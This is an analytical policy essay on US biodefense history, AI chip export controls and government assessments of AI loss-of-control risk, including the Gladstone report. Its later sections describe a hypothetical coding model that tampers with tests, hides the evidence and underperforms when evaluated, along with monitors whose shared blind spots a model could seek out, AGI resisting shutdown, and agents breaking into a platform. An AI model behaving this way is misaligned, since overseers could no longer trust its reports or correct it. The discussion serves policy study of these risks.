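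That last error has a precedent in the 1940s. In 1942 a committee of American scientists advised that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". American and British planners had little intelligence about German or Japanese germ weapons, so they assumed that their enemies had already done whatever they themselves could do. After the war they learned that Germany had almost no program, while Japan had been dropping fleas infected with plague. By then the United States had spent $44 million on its own program. In 1949 another committee recommended mainly better medical and civil defenses, but a year later the military decided to build biological weapons. It had eight agents ready for use against people and five for use against crops before President Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969.

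The same history includes some evidence against the committee's advice. The program's first project was a vaccine against rinderpest, a cattle disease, and the American and Canadian researchers considered the virus as a weapon only after they had the vaccine. It was the only successful vaccine the program developed and produced during the war. The United States made biological weapons in the 1940s, but there is no public evidence that it did so again after 2001, although the classification of so much of the work limits how far outsiders can confirm this. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, took on a project to help the Homeland Security program decide which studies to begin and when it knew enough about a threat to stop.

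### Bird flu in ferrets, and the accidents of 2014

Some of the most disputed work was public. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory or that someone would read about the experiment and repeat it. The ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived, so the altered strains were probably less deadly than the headlines suggested.

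The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases helped fund both experiments. It was also a main sponsor of the new biodefense research and paid for 13 regional level 3 laboratories at universities. The influenza money was for pandemic preparedness, however, so the experiments came from the wider expansion rather than from work on terrorism in particular.

A federal advisory board on biosecurity, created over worries about the misuse of biological research, asked the journals in December 2011 to leave out the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it recommended publication, and both papers appeared that year. The board could not compel anyone, but its requests delayed publication and started a public argument, and researchers suspended such experiments for a year. Its remit excluded classified government research, so it would have had no say if officials had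 commissioned the same experiments in secret.

In June 2014 a CDC bioterrorism laboratory sent colleagues anthrax that it wrongly believed to be dead, potentially exposing dozens of workers, none of whom fell ill. The agency then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. That summer government scientists also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room near Washington, but these dated from the 1950s and had nothing to do with the expansion. On July 11 the CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous material. Five days later, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO described oversight of such laboratories as fragmented and self-policing, much as it had in 2009. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make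 influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 with a new review process.

### What the country got for the money

The government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Under Project BioShield, created in 2004, it promised to buy drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market, such as treatments for inhaled anthrax and botulism. The project received $3.3 billion in its first two fiscal years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*. Its first large contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, collapsed in 2006 when the company missed its deadlines. Air samplers that Homeland Security began installing in large cities in 2003 raised many alarms over harmless natural microbes and detected no attack in their first decade. State laboratories improved more clearly. In 1998 only 12 of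 the 38 states that answered a survey had a level 3 public health laboratory, and by 2009 all 50 states did.

Because no large biological attack has followed the letters, nobody knows how well the stockpiles would work or whether they deterred anyone. COVID-19 gives better evidence of what biodefense spending achieved. The Pentagon's research agency began funding Moderna's work on messenger RNA vaccines in 2013. A federal office set up in 2006 to develop medical defenses against attacks and pandemics financed several of the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists at the Army institute where Ivins had worked helped test remdesivir against Ebola years before doctors gave it to COVID-19 patients. These benefits may well outweigh the harm done so far, since the letters are the only mass poisoning linked to an American biodefense laboratory. But the vaccine technology did not depend on making pathogens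 more dangerous, so its success is a weak argument for threat characterization.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

Biologists often have to make a modified germ to learn what it can do, so the research itself creates the hazard. AI testing usually measures a model that a company has already built, and testing whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons does not make it more capable. Testing can still produce dangerous by-products, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards. Cyber work is closer to biology, because software that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Misalignment research has its own version of threat characterization, in which scientists train models to deceive so that they can study deception. They call these models "model organisms", after laboratory animals. This work is fairly safe while the models are weaker than those already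 on sale.

The problem of secrecy carries over to AI more directly. Outsiders could challenge the H5N1 experiments because the work was unclassified, but they learned of the three secret projects only from reporters. If agencies classify their tests of AI models, independent scientists will be unable to check whether a reported danger is real or whether the testers have kept their tools for other uses. Officials have a good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped make a weapon would help others make one. Tucker proposed disclosing the existence of every biodefense project and withholding only the sensitive technical details, and an AI testing program could do the same.

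Spending may also create groups with an interest in continuing it. Federal biodefense spending stayed between $5 billion and $7 billion a year from 2002 to 2008, and by then universities, contractors and state governments had laboratories to maintain. The steady spending is consistent with lobbying by the recipients, but also with officials still believing in the threat. The fall in CDC's oversight budget during the building boom is stronger evidence of the recipients' influence, because many more institutions gained from a new laboratory than from another inspector. An agency with a large AI testing center would have a similar interest in describing the danger as grave, and so would the safety advocates who worked there.

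The biggest difference between biodefense and AI is the source of funding. Few institutions would have built anthrax laboratories without federal money, whereas AI companies have private investors and customers. Biodefense is therefore weak evidence that safety advocates speed up AI as a whole by working with national security agencies. It is stronger evidence for the narrower concern that they speed up tools with few civilian buyers, such as software for breaking into networks.

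Critics of American biodefense could also cite a treaty. They could compare the bomblet with Article I and ask why Washington had left it out of its declarations. No comparable treaty forbids governments to build AI tools for attack, so a critic who learned of such a project could call it reckless but could not accuse the government of violating a treaty.

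## Export controls on AI chips

The US government can withhold what AI developers need, even though it does not pay for most AI development. Since October 2022, it has barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Safety advocates and China hawks have supported these export controls together for longer than any other AI policy.

### Why chips are a point of control

Companies train frontier models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements showing that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them. Several of them then left to found a competitor, Anthropic. In the summer of 2020 Ben Buchanan, who studied hacking by governments, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He joined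 the Biden White House the next year.

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that few companies know how to make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from a small group of suppliers, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so it can forbid TSMC from making restricted chips for a Chinese customer. A government that wants to limit who trains large models therefore has only a few companies to regulate, and it can count the chips they ship.

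Chips are harder to count once they leave the factory. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, a US indictment alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, hiding that the real ones had gone to China.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred Nvidia and its American competitor AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The bureau also restricted chipmaking equipment. Companies could apply for licenses, but officials would refuse them by default. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

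The first limits were easy to design around, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections between them. In October 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. It also extended the licensing rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad and to other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he would have preferred to use the density limit from the start and to put much earlier restrictions on the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

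In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions would get access to large clusters of chips. BIS also controlled exports of some advanced models' weights for the first time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American officials wanted to keep the ability to build the most capable systems physically in the United States and its closest allies. Industry and several partner countries protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

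President Trump's policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits, and in July it agreed to grant them. Later that year Trump approved sales of the stronger H200. A BIS rule of January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review, subject to a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and outside testing, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

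Chinese companies had meanwhile found ways around the controls. Some bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on May 31 reminding sellers that they needed a license to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Others rented time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, so the chips never entered China. BIS addressed this remote access in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion calculations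 a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the new rule formally ends most of the diffusion rule. The new rule also ends the controls on model weights, five months after the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

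*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding up tighter controls. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China. BIS was also claiming a power it had earlier seemed to think it lacked. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had backed a bill to change the law. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, but it never became law. Securitization theory predicts that officials who invoke a threat will take this kind of step, acting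 without the legislation they had once asked for.

On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping even the licensed chips to China. Those chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of such sales, had lost his job as chief executive the week before. He left amid press reports about his relationship with an executive at a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips.

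### The people and the money behind the controls

Buchanan says the push for controls began in 2021 with a small White House group that included Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Tantum Collins and himself. Most officials were busy with COVID-19 and Afghanistan at the time, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Several people involved came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later worked in the White House science office and then became head of RAND, a research organization with close ties to the Pentagon.

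CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes these connections and recounts a WIRED report that traced the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the science office. The article says that the foundation, the think tanks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "appear to have shaped the administration's thinking". It also discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder.

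The connections show how the idea reached the White House, but not that the grants bought a policy. Buchanan responds that the controls make sense whether or not anyone expects AI to match human ability across the board. Officials justified them by pointing out that the same chips are useful for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, also gave a military reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying that AI will drive the future of military operations. Buchanan also says that the richest lobbyists, chief among them Nvidia, opposed the controls and lost. He has a stake in the matter, since he was defending his own policy and, as he disclosed in the interview, now advises companies including Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has called for tighter controls.

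The October 2022 rules are good evidence that access brings real power. People who had thought seriously about catastrophic risk chose the target and persuaded senior officials who were not already asking for it. Hawks would probably have restricted some technology anyway, but perhaps not AI chips, and not before ChatGPT. However, hawks soon had more influence over the policy. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes both parties in Congress cheering the controls, Republicans asking for more, and BIS adding rule after rule until January 2025. Advocates also could not protect the parts of the policy that suited them best. The diffusion rule offered chips in return for safety and security conditions, but opposition from industry and foreign governments brought it down within months.

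### The case for a lead

Advocates who support the controls on safety grounds usually argue that a lead over China gives American developers time, which they can use to make their systems safe, and that the controls provide this lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", where he wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety and that a tight race would carry the greatest risks.

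Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, describes an "entente strategy" and credits the idea to a RAND draft. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront those that refused with a stronger military. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Amodei again called for tight controls, arguing that they would help decide whether China could match the United States at the frontier. His strategy would require the allies to use their lead to change other governments, which Aschenbrenner's safety argument does not.

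*The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026), written by two of the officials who worked on the controls, argues that the United States and its allies must not lose the contest over AI, but that how they win matters most. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan said that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. He also warned that Beijing may be overconfident about its ability to control the technology. That would be a reason to care which country is ahead, even if both face the same technical problems.

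### Whether the controls created a lead

The evidence on computing power favors the controls, though it comes largely from interested parties. Introl, which sells AI hardware services, says that the controls have widened the gap between the United States and China. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". The article also describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to go to China. If the study is right, developers have found ways around the controls, but they probably would not go to that trouble if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

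American companies also have more chips than Chinese ones partly because they have more money. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies would probably have had more chips even without export rules, and nobody can say exactly how much the rules widened the gap.

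The US lead over China in AI models looks much smaller than its lead in chips. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, estimates that the lead in models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Chinese developers can copy published methods and learn from their competitors' models, and a shortage of chips has pushed them to use the ones they have more efficiently. Export controls may have kept the gap from closing entirely, but if the estimate is right, an advocate who counted on a year for safety work now has a few months at most.

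### Whether a lead buys time

Even if an American developer has a long lead over China, the time it can pause is usually limited by its lead over American competitors. Suppose Chinese developers are ten months behind the leading company and another American company is two months behind. The leader can pause for two months before it loses first place, unless the government makes all the American companies wait or they agree to wait together. Export controls can widen the ten-month gap but not the two-month one. So the argument that export controls give developers more time also depends on domestic regulation or coordination, which the advocates' allies among the China hawks have little reason to support.

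It also matters whether China is racing to build human-level AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for the technology, never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through industry. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward general AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for its economic and political goals over the next few years. If he is right, American developers have more time than talk of a race suggests, with or without controls. However, several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build human-level AI, and a government can change its plans quickly once it sees what a rival has built.

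### How the lead has been spent

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the controls is that a lead in computing power gives the United States time, and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points." In explaining how to use it, he talked mainly about the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and adopting them for national security, and he compared the United States to Britain and France, which invented the tank but used it less well than Germany later did. In his interviews about the book, he asks for the lead to serve both safety and national security. But an agency that hurries a new model into military use within weeks of its release uses time that a safety advocate wanted for testing.

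The Biden administration used some of the time to prepare. Biden's 2023 order imposed reporting duties, and Buchanan says the government hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up agencies' capacity on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Six months later, his AI Action Plan declared that the country was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI and called for fewer rules, faster construction and more purchases by the Pentagon. An administration with that goal tries to extend its lead rather than use it to prepare.

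Better evidence for the argument would be a company or government that delayed a system and explained that it could do so because China was far enough behind. A company that stops work after an accident is weaker evidence, since it might have stopped even with a competitor close behind. Federal policy since 2025 provides no example of a delay explained this way, and American companies have used the threat from China to argue for less caution. When California's legislature considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

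### China's own chip industry

Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build the chips it used to buy. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, cites the Chinese electronics company Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, made the related argument that the United States was better off with Chinese AI running on American chips.

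Huawei's revenue shows growth but not what caused it. Demand for AI chips has risen nearly everywhere, and a company that sells in a protected market would have done well in these years. Huawei's expected sales for 2026 average $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips in a single quarter that year, although they were two generations behind its best, which suggests that Chinese buyers still wanted older American chips when they could get them. (Prices differ, so revenue is only a rough guide to computing power.)

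The equipment rules may have helped Chinese manufacturers more than the chip rules did, because the equipment rules were too weak. American officials negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead of imposing a complete ban at once, and they sometimes restricted one factory but not its neighbor across the street. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Chinese companies had good reason to stock up while they could, and the threat of stricter controls probably made them hurry. Part of the growth that critics blame on the controls therefore came from equipment that stricter controls would have stopped. Buchanan accepts that a complete ban was an option and says he would have liked to do more, faster.

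Beijing would have wanted its own chips even without US export controls. *China's challenge to US tech supremacy grows as AI race reshapes rivalry* (Datta, 2026) reports that the Chinese government discouraged purchases from Nvidia after Washington had shut the company out of much of the market. If Beijing had wanted only to replace what it had lost, it would have encouraged companies to buy whatever the Americans still offered. But Chinese officials had also learned from the controls that Washington could cut off the supply, which made an offer to sell again less valuable to them.

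### Beijing's view

The Chinese government says the controls have little to do with security. On November 17, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the remote access rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has retaliated before by restricting American access to critical minerals and rare earths.

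Official Chinese complaints are part of the bargaining, but a commentary in Global Times, a state newspaper, makes an argument familiar from Western theories of the security dilemma. Its author, who directs an institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that when American restrictions hurt China's interests, China will strengthen its own technology and defenses. Washington may then see this as a new threat and add restrictions. He also fears that "arms control" could become a way to make the American lead permanent, which was Moscow's objection to the Baruch Plan. A supporter of the controls would answer that China began its push for technological independence years before they were imposed.

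The November rule came days before a summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where officials also planned to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation in the same statement. If Beijing goes ahead with the dialogue, that will weaken the claim that the controls make cooperation impossible, though the two sides may still have less to offer each other.

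### Critics who call the race a pretext

Some American critics reject the idea of an AI race with China altogether. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the China threat a manipulation that technology executives and officials use to justify an unpopular expansion of AI. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and asked for billions in government funding. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

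These critics are convincing about subsidies and deregulation, where companies profit from the fear of China. The pretext theory explains the export controls less well. They cost Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, a large market, and trade groups representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted stronger versions. The race story can do damage even when the people who tell it believe it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

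### Telling the two explanations apart

The evidence suggests that most of the AI rivalry between the United States and China would exist without the chip controls. In 2017, five years before the controls, China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Beijing has also pushed hard in industries the controls do not cover, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. The boom in American AI spending followed ChatGPT, which was released a month after the controls but was not a result of them.

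Export controls may also affect the race for chips and the race for models differently. They give Beijing a reason to spend more on chip factories, but they leave Chinese developers with less computing power for training. The criticism that controls speed up the race is therefore stronger for chips than for models. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, and according to Transformer, Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project to build human-level AI, even after four years of restrictions. The slowdown may prove temporary, however, if factories built in response to the controls eventually supply Chinese developers with plenty of chips.

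Changes in American policy offer a way to test whether export controls drive Chinese spending on domestic chips. Washington loosened the rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. If controls drive the spending, it should have grown more slowly while H200 sales were legal and should rise above its earlier trend in 2027. If it follows the same path through both changes, Beijing's own plans are the better explanation. The test is imperfect because Chinese planners may have expected the H200 sales to end and kept building regardless. Records of how Chinese ministries justified their budgets would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

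For the United States, the question is whether companies announce larger investments or shorter safety tests after Chinese advances, or mainly after gains by American competitors. DeepSeek's release of a model in January 2025 immediately prompted calls for deregulation, and Sacks cited the release to defend the repeal of Biden's order. The episode supports critics of race talk more than critics of export controls, because a Chinese success caused the alarm.

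## Government-commissioned assessments and loss of control

Officials could judge the chip controls with methods they already used, because the controls restricted a rival government's access to chips. With a misaligned AI system, there is no rival government to study. Several security institutions have still assessed advanced AI or paid others to do so, and their documents can be used to test whether the partnership sidelines misalignment.

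### Adversary-centered reasoning

Security analysts usually begin with an enemy. They ask what it can do (capability), what it wants to do (intent), and whether it could reach its target (opportunity), and they rate a threat as serious only if all three are present. Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American planners do not prepare for a British attack because Britain does not intend one. A terrorist group may have the intent but lack the capability. The method lets agencies with limited staff ignore most potential dangers. It also suggests remedies, such as denying the enemy materials, deterring it or guarding the target.

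Suppose a company trains a model to write software, giving it high scores when its code passes the tests. The model learns to tamper with the tests and hide the evidence. It cheats except when it recognizes an evaluation.

An analyst would first want to know what the model can do, but tests may not show this because the model may perform badly on purpose. Governments hide weapons too, but someone in the hostile government knows the true number and a spy can learn it, whereas nobody at the company that developed the model knows what it can do when it is trying.

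Intent is harder to assess. Analysts infer a government's intentions from its speeches, orders and intercepted calls, but the model's statements about its own aims come from the same training that taught it to give answers people like. The model learned to deceive the company because cheating earned points, without anyone planning the deception, and the habit can do as much damage as a plan would.

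This model already has the kind of opportunity an outsider would usually have to find, because the company gave it access to the code and passwords so that it could do its job. Its opportunities grow whenever a customer gives it more work.

An analyst who applies the method strictly will either drop the case for lack of an enemy or look for one, such as a foreign intelligence service that corrupted the training data. That possibility is worth checking, but if there was no such plot, the investigation will close with nothing found and the model will keep cheating.

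### Four methods from neighboring fields

Security agencies already use insider threat programs to guard against people whose access makes them dangerous. These programs limit each employee to the files the job requires, record what they do, and require two people to approve dangerous steps. A company can apply all of these controls to a model without knowing its aims, and some AI developers plan to rely on monitoring and access limits as a second line of defense in case training fails to produce an aligned model. Other parts of these programs work poorly on models. A model has no past for a background check to examine, and the threat of prison does not deter it. The two-person rule also fails if both approvers are copies of one model with the same flaw.

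Counterintelligence officers assume that a source may be lying. They check the source's reports against facts they already know and set traps that only a disloyal agent would fall into. This is good preparation for testing the deceptive coding model, because it teaches testers to ask whether a deceiver would also have passed. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model passes their test 95% of the time, and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognizes the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is still about 9.5%. If the testers disguise the test so well that a deceptive model passes only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 3.4%. Counterintelligence is a weaker guide in one respect, because it expects a double agent to have a foreign handler whom officers can follow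 and identify, and a misaligned model has no handler.

After a plane crash, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and recommend changes, whether or not anyone meant harm. Investigators could treat AI incidents the same way, and outside researchers reconstructed how OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. But the method works only if people can still learn from the accident, and those who fear loss of control worry that the first accident might leave people unable to do so.

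Reliability engineers estimate how often parts fail and add backups. If three independent monitors each miss one harmful action in ten, all three will miss the same action only once in a thousand. If the monitors share a blind spot, all three may miss the same one in ten. Unlike a valve, a capable model that is trying to avoid detection might search for such a blind spot, so the one-in-a-thousand estimate may be far too low.

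Unlike the search for an enemy, all four methods treat the system itself as a possible source of harm. They are most useful together, with insider controls to limit the damage, disguised tests to expose deception, and investigators to study the failures that get through. An agency still has to decide that the problem is its job, which was the first obstacle for people who tried to raise the risk of loss of control with the US government.

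### How the State Department came to commission the Gladstone report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers with graduate training in physics, were running a technology startup in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. They concluded that models would keep improving as developers made them larger, and began to study the risks. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie said that several people at Open Philanthropy had told them not to brief the government, warning that officials would hear that the technology was powerful, ignore the danger and start a Manhattan Project. The brothers followed the advice for about two weeks, then tested their case on a few officials who had no power to act on it. The officials thought it far-fetched but agreed that there might be something to worry about if the models kept improving.

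This is only Jeremie Harris's account, and he was defending his own decision. It does suggest that officials can follow an argument about loss of control, but the officials he and his brother briefed were not responsible for the problem. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but told the brothers that another team or department handled them. In late 2021 the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, the brothers' four-person company, won the $250,000 contract.

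The third author, Mark Beall, had been a Defense Department official. The team worked for thirteen months and consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials and people at cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO, in *Avoiding extinction*, that the company also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged its analysis and recommendations. The team delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it on March 11.

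### Two categories of risk

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) divides catastrophic risk from AI into weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. The paper defines loss of control as a possible result of failing to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains. Such a system could become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

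The report argues that an AI system could be dangerous without malice. A competent system finds effective ways to reach its goals, and for most goals these include gaining resources and influence and preventing people from switching it off before it finishes. VentureBeat quotes the report as calling a misaligned AGI dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". In threat analysis terms, the report infers something like intent from capability, since almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist its operators. The argument is theoretical, and the report acknowledges that the degree of risk is uncertain.

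They also connected the two categories, arguing that competition pushes companies to neglect safety and security, which makes both theft and loss of control more likely, and that every additional developer adds another place where either could happen. They called the dangers "WMD-like", after weapons of mass destruction. The phrase suited a bureau responsible for such weapons and probably helped it see AI as its business. It fits loss of control less well, because that danger involves AI systems resisting human control, which warheads don't do.

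The report's best-known figures provide little evidence about loss of control. The authors asked employees of leading AI companies to estimate privately the chance that an AI incident, including one caused by misuse, would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan notes in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the authors called these estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. No such incident occurred in 2024, which does not refute estimates of 4%, or even of 20%, but gives no support to the higher ones.

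### What Gladstone recommended

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. The executive branch would begin with interim safeguards, tighter controls on AI chips and an observatory to follow the technology. At the same time, the government would prepare for emergencies and pay for alignment research. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced models, with civil and criminal liability for companies that broke the rules. Finally, the United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify them.

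Several proposals adapt security methods to a danger without an enemy. The report takes its title from the principle that overlapping controls should protect against the failure of any one of them. It also calls for an "indications and warnings" system, which is how intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack, such as troops moving to a border, so that officials would know in advance which signs of an AI incident to look for. (Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who is not one of the authors, made a similar appeal in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), he asked officials to take evidence of AI systems acting autonomously as seriously as the intelligence warnings before September 11, 2001.)

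The assessment also borrows the idea of "breakout" time from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. In the assessment, it means how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best existing one. One example sets rules to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4. Breakout time measures how quickly others could acquire a dangerous model, so it fits weaponization better than loss of control, which could begin at the leading company itself.

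The Gladstone report's most controversial idea was to ban training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, reviewed the details in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). The report's example set the first licensing tier at 10^24 calculations and the forbidden tier at 10^25. Researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which was already on sale and would have been at about twice the limit. A co-author replied that the numbers only illustrated the method and that a regulator would choose its own. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat them as proposals anyway. He considered 10^27 the lowest realistic limit.

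### Official status and reception

The first page of the report says its contents are the responsibility of the authors and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN. When asked about the report, a White House spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. The State Department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors, the question the contract was meant to help answer.

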